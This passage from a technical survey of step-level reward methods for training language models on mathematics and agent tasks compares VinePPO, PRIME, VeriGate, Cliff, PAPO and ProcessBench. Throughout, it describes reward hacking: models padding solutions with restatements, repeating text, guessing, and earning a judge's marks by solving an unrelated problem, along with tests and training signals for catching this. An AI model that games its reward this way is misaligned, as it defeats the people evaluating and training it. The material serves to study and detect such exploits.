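The first three columns of tests agree with the published results on the card problem, in which the length penalty failed all three padding tests, length normalisation failed on repeated endings, and Clip and Delta kept the returns bounded. PURE fails slightly because, at its temperature, many middling steps dilute the weight of the worst one. With 100 copies of the restatement, the total reaches 0.46, but the gain is limited because the total can't exceed the highest step score. Conditional rewards can't fail any of the four tests if the added steps leave the earlier scores unchanged, because no added step can earn more than zero.

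A useful summary is the share of pairs in which the original scores at least as high as the altered copy. *HARVE* (2026) uses a similar measure for reward models that score whole answers, but counts ties as failures. Ties should count as passes here, because step differences produce them by design. Each test is best reported separately, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. Eight reward models in *HARVE* preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but one of them did so in only 21% of pairs when the hacked answer had its hedges removed.

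Comparing totals wouldn't have revealed the rephrasing problem, since a scheme can keep the total fixed and still give too much credit to one step. One can check for this by inserting a restatement at the start of a solution and comparing its credit, after subtracting the baseline, with the average credit of the steps the model would normally write there. The restatement should not get more credit than that average. This check is worth running for step differences too, because a difference of zero can be better than average when the prover is much stronger than the base policy.

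Three more alterations test for the failures seen with PURE. The first replaces the solution with "Thank you.", the second replaces it with a plan that contains no calculation, and the third removes all blank lines from the solution. The first two should score below a real solution, and the third should leave the return about the same.

Another quick check is to use the reward model to select from increasing numbers of sampled solutions. If accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows, the reward model is giving some wrong answers higher scores than correct ones. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they trained their model without labels for the first error. Its accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128, although the chance that at least one candidate was correct rose from 73.8% to 90.2%. With the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6%.

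### Signals to watch during training

Passing these tests doesn't rule out exploits that nobody thought to test, so the training run needs monitoring as well. The basic record is the step reward, the accuracy on checked answers, the number of steps, the length in tokens and the amount of repetition. A rising reward with falling accuracy is the clearest warning, and the other figures help to find the cause:

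| What accompanies the rising reward | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| More steps, many of them very short | A sum of positive scores |
| Fewer steps of growing length | A baseline subtracted from every step |
| Very short or empty answers | A scorer that can't tell when an answer is finished, or a cost for every step |
| More repetition among answers marked correct | A checker that looks only at the final answer |

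Zhang and colleagues measure repetition by counting the distinct two-word sequences in an answer, dividing by the total number of two-word sequences, and subtracting the result from 1. They do the same for three-word sequences and take the higher value. The text "step done step done step done" contains five two-word sequences, two of them distinct, so it scores 0.6. Longer texts naturally repeat more, so evaluators should compare the scores with the starting model's scores on answers of similar length. They also have to read samples, because this measure misses ideas repeated in different words.

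Repetition and length should be measured separately for correct and wrong answers. In the run that collapsed at update 365, the warning sign was that correct answers began to repeat themselves and run into the length limit. Averages over all answers would have hidden this, because wrong answers had been repetitive from early on. The collapse took about five updates, while Cheng and colleagues saved their models every 50, so an automatic stop should respond to the first few correct answers that show these problems.

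A final test is to train the same starting model on the same problems with the outcome reward alone. The comparison has to cover the full run, because a model trained with normalised step scores was within a point of outcome-only training after two epochs but 18 points behind after five. Several runs of each kind are better than one, because the gains from step rewards that remain after these tests are often no larger than the differences between runs.

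## Training with step differences: methods, costs and measured gains

A step reward that passes the tests for exploits must still improve training enough to justify the extra work. Rewarding the final answer takes one solution and one check, while scoring every step takes additional rollouts, another model or another reader. Most published gains over outcome-only training are between one and four points of accuracy, and few of the experiments use the same computing budget for both methods.

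### VinePPO: fresh rollouts in place of a value network

The most literal way to train on step differences is to measure them during training. In PPO, a second network, the *value network*, predicts the success rate at each prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues removed this network and kept the rest of PPO. For each solution that the model writes in training, VinePPO does the following:

1. Cut the solution into steps. For MATH problems the cuts fall at line breaks and punctuation, never inside a formula, and steps longer than 100 characters are split again where possible, for instance at an equals sign.
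2. Sample K = 9 rollouts from every prefix with the current model, and check their answers.
3. Give every token of step k the weight p̂_k − p̂_(k−1).
4. Update the model on the original solution and discard the rollouts.

Each step gets credit only for its own difference in success rate, not for a sum of differences. Because the rollouts come from the model being trained, the average update is the same as with the outcome reward for any K, even K = 1.

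A solution of six equal steps needs 54 rollouts, which contain as much text as 31.5 further solutions. The measured slowdown is much smaller, because modern inference software generates many short rollouts at once and the model does not train on them. PPO also has costs that VinePPO avoids, including 112 GB of memory for the value network of a 7-billion-parameter model. On MATH, with the same hardware for both methods, the figures were:

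| Model | Time per update, PPO | Time per update, VinePPO | Reduction in updates to match PPO's best | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The saving for the larger model fits the average times per update. For the smaller model, those times would suggest a saving of about 1.9x, not 3.0x.

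VinePPO achieved higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods that give every token in a solution the same weight, with both models and on both GSM8K and MATH. Its lead was wider on MATH, the harder set. The 7B model trained with PPO scored 42.8% on MATH.

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true success rate of many prefixes from 256 rollouts each. The value network scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance, but for most of the training run it did little better than chance at picking the best of five next steps sampled from the same prefix. Its estimates also got worse towards the end of a solution, where estimates from rollouts become more accurate.

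An estimate counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the true rate. VinePPO's estimates were correct for 70% to 90% of prefixes, and those of PPO's network for at most 65%. Nine rollouts can't produce an estimate that close to a true rate of 0.50, since the nearest possible values are 0.44 and 0.56. Most prefixes in these runs must therefore have had success rates near 0 or 1, where rollouts have the same outcome and an idle step gets a weight of exactly zero.

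For steps that neither help nor hurt, the measured difference is noise. In one published example, a harmless line that rewrites a fraction gets −0.3 and the next line gets +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues comment that neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful. One unlucky batch of rollouts from the point between the two lines would produce this pattern, because a low estimate there lowers the first difference and raises the second.

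### Whether a model's own differences add anything

Setlur and colleagues object that differences measured under the current policy give the same expected update as the outcome reward, which is mathematically correct, and conclude that a useful step reward has to come from a different prover. VinePPO replies that training uses a finite sample rather than the expected update, and that the noise in that sample determines how fast the model learns.

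The comparison with PPO tests this reply more cleanly than it first appears. The settings were tuned for PPO alone and reused for VinePPO, so the tuning did not favour VinePPO. In the best setting for PPO, the weight is the outcome minus the value network's prediction. A prediction that depends only on the prefix is a baseline, so even a badly biased network leaves the average update unchanged. Apart from PPO's clipping and rescaling, the two methods therefore follow the same update on average and differ only in noise. Kazemnejad and colleagues also varied K, which affects only the noise, on the smaller model. Accuracy rose as K increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

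The restatement in the six-step example has a true credit of zero, so the mean square of its weight measures only noise. The success rate at that step is 0.60, and GRPO's baseline for the problem is 0.40.

| Weight on the restatement | Mean square | Text generated, in solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome minus GRPO's baseline | 0.28 | 1 |
| Outcome minus the exact success rate | 0.24 | 1 |
| VinePPO, K = 1 | 0.48 | 4.5 |
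| VinePPO, K = 3 | 0.16 | 11.5 |
| VinePPO, K = 9 | 0.05 | 32.5 |

PPO would have had a mean square of 0.24 even with a perfect value network, because the weight would still depend on one lucky or unlucky ending. So VinePPO must also benefit from averaging nine endings instead of using one, not only from repairing a poor network.

The best argument against VinePPO, also in the table, is that GRPO could have used the same amount of text to train on 32 solutions and cut the noise 32-fold, while VinePPO's nine rollouts per prefix cut it only about fivefold. Rollouts are worthwhile only if something other than generation is scarce, such as time for training passes, which the discarded rollouts don't need, or good problems. The measured times suggest that training passes mattered a great deal in these experiments, since generating 30 times as much text made an update only two to five times slower.

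Comparing VinePPO with larger-group GRPO at equal running time would settle the matter. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the two methods at an equal number of training solutions, 64 per problem, but reported running times only against PPO. Setlur and colleagues showed that a well-chosen prover beats outcome-only training by six or seven points, but they didn't compare it with fresh rollouts of the current policy using equal compute. The evidence so far fits both positions, that own-policy differences add no new direction and that they can still make training faster.

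*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation. It keeps GRPO's single outcome and changes only how much each token counts, according to its position, so an idle step gets the same credit as any other step in its place. Parthasarathi and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of about 3 points across five mathematics benchmarks, and 4.5 points for a 7B model, with no noticeable increase in running time. One variant gives more weight to early tokens and another to late ones, and they report that all their variants beat GRPO. Gains of this size evidently don't require identifying which steps mattered, which is a reason for caution about what any such gain means.

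Rollouts take much more compute as solutions get longer. A trace of 10,000 tokens split into 100 equal steps would need about 4.5 million tokens of rollouts at K = 9. Most work since VinePPO has therefore looked for a substitute.

### DeepSeek's objections and what has changed

The sceptical case comes largely from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose researchers introduced GRPO. Its 2024 paper DeepSeekMath compared rewards for the final answer with rewards for every step and found only a small advantage for step rewards. The step-reward version of GRPO normalised scores from a trained process reward model and credited each token with the sum of the scores for the steps that followed, so the comparison did not test step differences.

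The DeepSeek-R1 paper of January 2025 went further and left process reward models out of large-scale training. It gave these reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be too poor, and human labels don't scale.
- A learned reward model invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the training pipeline.

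Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe much the same obstacles in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. They add that a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach, so absolute correctness is an ambiguous target.

Some of these objections are now weaker. Newer methods can score single tokens or whole turns of an agent, so it matters less where a step begins and ends. They can also update the scorer from final answers alone, and general-purpose models have become decent at finding where a solution goes wrong. Reward hacking is still a problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained with step rewards and evaluated each run at its end or at the last usable checkpoint before it degenerated, so the reported accuracies don't reflect any later degeneration.

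The need for step-level credit has grown. On hard problems, every attempt in a group often fails, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found this for 45.6% of MATH problems with a 1.5B model and for 82.9% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection.

### Log-probability ratios

One substitute for rollouts compares two language models. If a trained model is more likely to write a step than the *reference model* it started from, the training must have favoured that step. The score is:

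β · log [ π_trained(a_k | s_(k−1)) / π_ref(a_k | s_(k−1)) ]

It takes one pass through each model and no sampling. Its link to success rates is exact in an ideal case. Suppose the trained model perfectly maximises the outcome reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For text without tools, the score then equals S(p_k) − S(p_(k−1)), where

S(p) = β · log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

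and p is the *reference model's* success rate. When β is large, S(p) is close to p and the score is the ordinary step difference, with the reference model as prover. When β is small, the score approaches β times the logarithm of the ratio p_k / p_(k−1). If the success rates in the six-step example belong to the reference model, the scores are:

| Step k | What the step does | Step difference | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 0.05 |
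|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up the right equation | +0.20 | +0.19 | +0.020 |
| 2 | Restates the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Makes an arithmetic slip | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.055 |
| 4 | Finds and fixes the slip | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.059 |
| 5 | Completes the calculation | +0.30 | +0.22 | +0.019 |
| 6 | States the answer | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.003 |

So in theory, a step that contributes nothing scores zero. But the trained model is never the perfect model the theory assumes, and the score also reflects every habit that training changed for other reasons.

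#### PRIME

PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that a model trained only on outcomes can yield step scores if its outcome score is a log-ratio. PRIME trains a separate language model as the scorer. The scorer's score for a whole solution is the sum over all tokens of β times the log-ratio, with β = 0.05, and training raises that sum for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Each token's term in the sum then serves as its score, so no step labels are needed. As the policy improves, PRIME keeps updating the scorer on the policy's newest solutions, which requires checking only their answers.

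*rePIRL* (2026) points out that the method assumes the final reward is exactly the sum of the step rewards, each of which is a difference between neighbouring values. *MT-RewardTree* (2025), which applies the idea to translation, describes the running total as an expected outcome reward, like a Q-value. Strictly, the total is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which gives the best continuations more weight than the rest. The average also uses the scorer's rating of each outcome, not a check of the answer.

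PRIME sums these token rewards from each token to the end of the solution. Without a discount, this sum telescopes to the scorer's output for the whole solution minus a number that depends only on the prefix. On average, the dense rewards therefore steer the model towards the same goal as a single learned outcome score would, but they can reduce noise, as in VinePPO.

PRIME's token rewards do not telescope exactly, however, because PRIME subtracts from each one the average token reward of the other solutions to the same problem. A token that contributes nothing therefore gets minus that average instead of zero, and the total reward again depends on the solution's length.

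Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after a short round of fine-tuning and measured average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks:

| Training | Updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 28.8 |
| Outcome only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8 |
| PRIME | 160 | 36.5 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

After equal numbers of updates, PRIME scores 4.1 points higher than outcome-only training. The reported gain of 15.1 points is over the fine-tuned model, and outcome-only training gained 8.1 points over that same model. The size of PRIME's lead depends on the checkpoint, because its average stayed flat between updates 80 and 160 and then rose by 4.5 points. The training reward curve is steadier evidence, and it shows PRIME reaching the outcome-only level with 2.5 times fewer samples. However, PRIME uses more compute per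 update because it also runs and trains the scorer.

The scorer did worse when it stayed fixed instead of being updated, and also when Cui and colleagues first trained it on extra solutions. For problems with checkable answers, this is a fairly good answer to DeepSeek's complaint about retraining. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. It trains its own log-ratio scorer on pairs of runs instead, which only requires one run to be better than the other.

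#### Progress advantage

In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) train no scorer. They take two published models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, and score an agent's actions by the log-ratio between them, which they call the *progress advantage*. They prove that it equals the advantage of an action, even when the environment's responses are random, provided the trained model is optimal for a reward with the penalty described above.

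The log-ratio avoids a problem that success rates have with tools. A search query that finds its document half the time showed a change in success rate of +0.3 or −0.3, depending on whether the search happened to find it. The log-ratio depends only on the query and the text before it, so the search result doesn't affect it.

The method assumes optimality, which Oh and colleagues concede is hardly possible to test for published models. The training that turns a base model into its finished version involves much more than a reward for solving tasks. If it also taught the model to repeat a customer's request politely, that sentence would score well even though it doesn't help solve the task.

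They had two models attempt tasks in tool calling, online shopping and customer service eight times each and kept the run with the best score. Average success on four benchmarks, in per cent, was:

| How the run is chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Best competing scorer | 33.6 | 55.8 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Any successful run, if there is one | 45.4 | 67.5 |

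The figures slightly overstate the method's advantage because Oh and colleagues picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, though they report that one fixed rule also beats the other scorers. The gain came mostly from the shopping and airline tasks. On the other two benchmarks, the chosen run was never better than the single run a model produces by always taking its most likely token.

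In a smaller experiment, Oh and colleagues trained a 3B model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and used the score to choose among 128 runs per puzzle. The result depended heavily on the reference model. With the model that training started from as the reference, this selected a successful run every time. When they used the base model from one stage earlier instead, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points. All of these tests involved choosing among or diagnosing finished runs, so they give no evidence of gains in training.

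### Gains in the probability of a known answer

When an agent is trained to search for facts, the trainer knows the correct answer in advance and can measure the probability that the model assigns to it after every turn. The *information gain* of a turn is the rise in this probability, averaged over the answer's length. *A²TGPO* (2026) takes this signal from an earlier method called IGPO. Computing it takes one extra pass through the model per turn. The last turn gets the ordinary outcome reward.

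*CIGPO* (2026) uses logarithms and a frozen reference model:

Δ_t = log p_ref(answer | question, evidence up to turn t) − log p_ref(answer | question, evidence before turn t)

This is close to a step difference, except that the model has to answer at once, as with the forced answers of Qu and colleagues. It assumes that the answer is short and has one standard wording. Logarithms give the most credit to the first clue. A document that raises the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 earns 2.3, and one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.95 earns 0.64.

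An idle turn earns about zero, as it should, but so does a necessary turn that brings no evidence yet, such as logging in to a database. An ordinary success rate would rise after the login, because the model could then use the database. In *CIGPO*, later rewards don't make up for this, because each turn keeps only its own gain. The agent's gain also includes whatever the tool returned, so a search is rewarded even when its result was lucky.

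*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar measure to allocate a fixed budget of rollouts. Its search agents branch more often from turns after which the correct answer has become more likely.

Where no short answer exists, a trainer can ask the agent to estimate its own progress. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the model looks back over a run, estimates its progress at each step, and is rewarded for the differences between steps. It receives a second reward when the estimates it made during the run agree with the later ones. An idle step gets zero if the model reports that it made no progress. However, the model's reward depends on its own reports, which may not match its actual progress.

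### Judges that find the first mistake

A language model can also read a failed solution and identify where it went wrong. The model estimates correctness, as the human annotators did in 2022, instead of measuring success rates. It does not distinguish between the steps before the mistake.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *InT* for long traces, where they consider branched rollouts too computationally demanding to use. In the failed solutions they examined, more than 60% of first mistakes came after the fiftieth step. The model compares its failed attempt with a written reference solution, finds the first mistake and writes a single step to replace it. After discarding replacements that give away the answer, the researchers fine-tune the model on the steps before the mistake followed by the replacement. They then apply ordinary reinforcement learning.

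They did use rollouts to check the replacements, on 334 problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts:

| Rollouts continue from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The steps before the mistake | 0.0726% | 31 |
| The same steps plus the mistake | 0.0713% | 29 |
| The same steps plus the replacement | 1.56% | 80 |
| The same, but with a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |

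The mistake has a step difference of almost zero because the model was going to fail anyway, so measuring the model's own success rate can't reveal the error with any number of rollouts. Comparing the mistake with a better step exposes it immediately, but most of the improvement comes from the information in the reference solution.

A 4B model trained with both *InT* and reinforcement learning scored nearly 14 points higher than the starting model on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems. This gain includes the effect of reinforcement learning, so only part of it can come from the corrections. The model also learns to imitate the steps before the mistake, so any idle steps there become more likely along with the useful ones.

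In Cliff, Han and colleagues use the location of the student's mistake in reinforcement learning. A teacher model first solves the problem, and it marks the student's mistakes only if a program confirms the teacher's answer. Otherwise, that group of solutions gets ordinary GRPO. Han and colleagues chose λ = 0. With this setting, an idle step in a failed solution gets almost no credit if it comes before the mistake and a penalty if it comes after. An idle step in a correct solution gets the full positive credit.

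Han and colleagues compared the teachers' judgments with human annotations on 100 solutions. Given a correct reference solution, the three teachers agreed with the answer checker on 91% to 93% of solutions. They were less accurate at locating errors. The strongest teacher placed the error within one sentence of where people had marked it in 80% of the wrong solutions, and the two open models did so in 52% and 57%. A wrong reference solution lowered the weakest teacher's agreement with the answer checker to 51%, about chance, which is why Cliff verifies the teacher's answer first.

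Cliff also comes with the most informative control in this literature. In a variant of GRPO, the same teacher judges each solution but gives one verdict for all of it. The difference between this variant and Cliff isolates the value of knowing *where* the mistake is. For the Qwen3-4B student, average accuracy in per cent was:

| Teacher | Subject | GRPO, no teacher | GRPO, teacher's verdict | Cliff |
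|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Mathematics | 61.7 | 62.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Mathematics | 61.7 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | Mathematics | 61.7 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| Strongest | Programming | 24.2 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Programming | 24.2 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | Programming | 24.2 | 24.8 | 25.6 |

Across both students, Cliff outperformed training on the same teacher's outcome verdict in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.1 points in mathematics and 0.8 in programming. This is good evidence that step credit provides a benefit that better outcome judging doesn't. The advertised 7% gain over GRPO is relative and equals about 2 points. However, answers in these tests averaged about 1,500 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about traces ten times as long. Cliff also requires running a teacher, which plain GRPO does not.

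### Step scores only where every attempt fails

*VeriGate* uses step rewards only when the outcome reward provides no training signal. If a group contains both right and wrong solutions, training is ordinary GRPO. If every solution is wrong, a process reward model scores the steps, and each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation.

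These are sums of absolute scores, so a restatement that scores 0.9 adds 0.9 to the credit of every earlier step before rescaling. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a model can't gain by shifting or scaling all scores in a group equally, but the proof doesn't cover padding a single solution with restatements. The gate limits the damage, because a padded wrong answer earns nothing extra if any solution in the group is right.

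Qwen2.5 models were trained on mathematics problems and tested on six benchmarks. The abstract reports improvements of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model. These figures are averages of relative gains, and small benchmarks dominate them. The largest contribution for the 7B model is a rise on AIME from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more problem solved out of 30. The average score rose by 3.0 percentage points for the 1.5B model and 1.6 for the 7B model.

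The variants of the small model show where the gain came from:

| Training of the 1.5B model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version without step scores | 26.6 |
| Step scores on all problems, without the gate | 21.7 |
| Gate, one combined score per solution | 26.7 |
| Gate, each step's own score only | 25.3 |
| *VeriGate* | 27.8 |

Removing the gate from *VeriGate* lowers the score by six points and leaves the model worse than one trained with GRPO. With the gate, dividing credit among the steps adds 1.1 points over giving the whole solution a single score. A better-corrected GRPO gets within 1.2 points of *VeriGate* without a process reward model. When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on problems the model still couldn't solve after a first round of GRPO, the share of correct answers stayed close to zero with every method they tried, including their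 own.

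## Where success rates misjudge a step

The gains in the last section are gains in correct final answers, and a success rate measures the same thing earlier in the solution. It shows whether a step helps a given model reach an answer that the checker accepts, not whether the step is true. A model can be helped by a false step or get no help from a true one.

### True steps and useful steps

The table gives illustrative success rates for four situations. The absolute score of each step is the rate after it.

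| Situation | What the step does | Sound? | Rate before | Rate after | Step difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling errors | Counts the whole numbers from 5 to 14 as 14 − 5 | No | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Cancelling errors | Works out 14 − 5 as 10 | No | 0.10 | 0.98 | +0.88 |
| Lucky guess | Picks the right option out of four, without a reason | No | 0.20 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
| Method too hard | Makes a valid substitution | Yes | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
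| Check | Puts a right answer back into the equation | Yes | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |

There are ten whole numbers from 5 to 14, since both ends count. The model fails to add one and then miscalculates 14 − 5 as 10, which happens to give the right count. The miscalculation receives the highest credit in the table, while the true statement 14 − 5 = 9 would have lowered the success rate further. This does little harm to training, because the −0.80 for failing to add one discourages the mistake that lets the false arithmetic produce the right answer. But +0.88 is wrong as a label for whether the step is correct.

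The guess does more harm. Suppose at this point the model guesses half the time, with a 25% chance of being right, and otherwise works the problem through, with a 15% chance. Its success rate is then 0.20. A correct guess gets a credit of +0.80 and a wrong one −0.20, so guesses average +0.05, while attempts to work the problem through average −0.05. Training will therefore make guessing more common. More rollouts would not help, because the estimate is accurate and guessing does get more answers accepted.

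The substitution fails only because this model can't finish the calculation that follows. A stronger model's success rate might rise from 0.90 to 0.95 after the same step. With eight rollouts and hard labels, the valid step enters the dataset as an error 43% of the time.

When a check exposes a mistake, the success rate might rise from 0.10 to 0.60. When the work was already right, a check barely changes the rate, but it can still be very useful to a reader who doesn't know the answer. Suppose the model's finished work is right 80% of the time, and its checks pass all correct work and expose 90% of wrong work. After a passed check, the reader can be 98% confident in the work instead of 80%. The success rate doesn't capture this gain because it is measured against an answer that is already known.

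### Labels from rollouts, a model judge and people

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is now a common test of whether a model can find the first false step in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each. A solution stayed in the set only if three annotators out of at most five agreed, which excluded about 30% of solutions.

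Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare labels from three sources, training a 7B reward model on each. The table gives each model's ProcessBench score, which balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. It also gives the percentage of right answers when the model picks one of eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Best of 8 |
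|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The comparison between rollouts and the judge is the best controlled because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels cover other solutions, and ProcessBench favours them because its task is much the same as the one those annotators did. Still, these differences do not easily explain why rollout labels do best on grade-school problems and far worse than the others on olympiad problems.

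On OlympiadBench, the reward model trained on rollout labels reported an error in 59% of the flawless solutions, compared with 3% for the model trained on judge labels and 13% for the one trained on human labels. This may be because the completing model often can't finish valid but difficult work. Rollout labels can also lead a model to miss errors. One trained on the older *Math-Shepherd* labels passed 94% of the flawless solutions but located only 7% of the errors.

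The order reverses when the reward model has to pick an answer, though only one point separates the three, and a simple majority vote (66.2%) beats them all. This test counts only right answers, so a reward model loses points by marking down a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step.

Such solutions are the hardest test of whether a reward model evaluates the reasoning. Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, has 259 of them. A Qwen 7B model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 1.2% of these, and one trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%. The version that Zhang and colleagues released, trained on rollout labels that a judge had confirmed, located it in 56.0%. They also found that four published models, including the original *Math-Shepherd* one, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so these models were largely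 grading the answer.

The two kinds of score also need to be combined differently to judge a whole solution. One can multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, but multiplying success rates counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked best for models trained on rollouts, while using the product or minimum of the step scores worked best for models trained on human or judge labels.

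General-purpose models can find false steps without using success rates. In the same tests, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9, while the best process reward model scored 78.3. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that step annotations remain particularly important on ProcessBench, where a reward model trained on pseudo-labels scored very low.

### How often right answers rest on false steps

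Uesato and colleagues published the first measurements in 2022. A model trained on final answers alone had a wrong step in 19.8% of its right answers, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. In one solution they reproduce, the model trained on final answers calculates how many face masks a man uses in two days. It writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the right total.

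Those experiments also support using success rates. Choosing among the imitating model's solutions with a success-rate predictor cut the share with a wrong step from 11.4% to 4.4%. Training against the predictor as well lowered it to 3.4%, the lowest figure in the study. On grade-school problems, a false step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding success mostly rewards valid steps too. Uesato and colleagues expect this link to be weaker elsewhere, for instance where manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

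Within mathematics, a right answer is weaker evidence of correct steps when the problem is harder. Among ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer, the share with a wrong step is 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

Recent frontier models do better. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Of 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In 22 of these, the false step did not invalidate the argument. Eight were in a line of thought that the model repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that could not change the requested answer. The other two solutions lacked a valid argument. In one, the model was asked whether a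 bridge mute lowers a violin's resonance frequency and correctly said yes, but it argued from a drop in amplitude.

The 16% and the 52% are not directly comparable. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution, while Yeadon and colleagues let a plausible unsupported claim pass. Their lead author also had to settle 16 of the 24 cases. Definitions matter even more for the highest figures. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It counts reasoning as flawed if it scores below 0.8. Its average on GSM8K is 55%, while the ProcessBench annotators found 3.5%, and weaker models can hardly account for a gap that wide.

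In *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether reasoning stays faithful to a supplied text, 49.5% of solutions with an unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model had used a remembered fact instead of the text, and the two happened to agree. Sometimes it corrected itself later. The corresponding share for the physics questions is 22%.

### A habit that success rates hardly pay for

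*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the written solution as well as the answer. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scores each solution that reaches the right answer, giving 1 for complete and correct work, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The training program rescales these scores using only the solutions with right answers, then adds them to GRPO's ordinary credit. Each solution gets one score, with no separate credit for individual steps.

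Take eight solutions, of which four are wrong, three are right with full marks and one is right with half marks. The credits are:

| Reward | Right, full marks | Right, half marks | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Answer multiplied by mark | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| PAPO | +1.58 | −0.73 | −1.00 |

PAPO therefore discourages a right answer with sloppy working almost as strongly as a wrong answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 51.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% for rewarding the answer alone and 46.7% for the multiplied reward. Replacing the judge's marks with random ones gave worse results than using no marks, so the content of the judgement mattered.

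On problems that both trained models solved, the PAPO model wrote an explicit check in 47.7% of its solutions, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on answers alone. For example, both solved log₂(log₂(2x − 2)) = 2, but only the PAPO model substituted x = 9 back into the equation. Scoring that check by success rate would have given it almost no credit, as in the last row of the opening table.

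The judge's instructions never mention checking. In a separate sample, the judge gave correct answers an average of 0.88 when they included a check and 0.84 when they didn't. Human markers showed a similar gap (0.86 and 0.83). Rescaling within small groups can magnify this difference, which may be how the habit of checking grew.

The judge can't replace the answer check. When Tan and colleagues trained on the judge's marks alone, accuracy reached 44.0%, but then the solutions grew longer. After update 600, accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates. By then the model had learned to earn marks without solving the problem it was given. On one hard number-theory problem, all three sampled solutions began sensibly, then drifted into the same unrelated exercise about two vectors and solved that neatly instead.

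### When the answer checker is wrong

A success rate is really the probability that the checker accepts the answer. Suppose the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, however the model reached them. If p is the true success rate and d the true step difference, the measured values are:

measured rate = b + (a − b)p

measured difference = (a − b)d

If a checker accepts 98% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones at random, every difference in success rate shrinks by 4% and the ranking of steps stays the same. Random mistakes by the checker are therefore fairly harmless.

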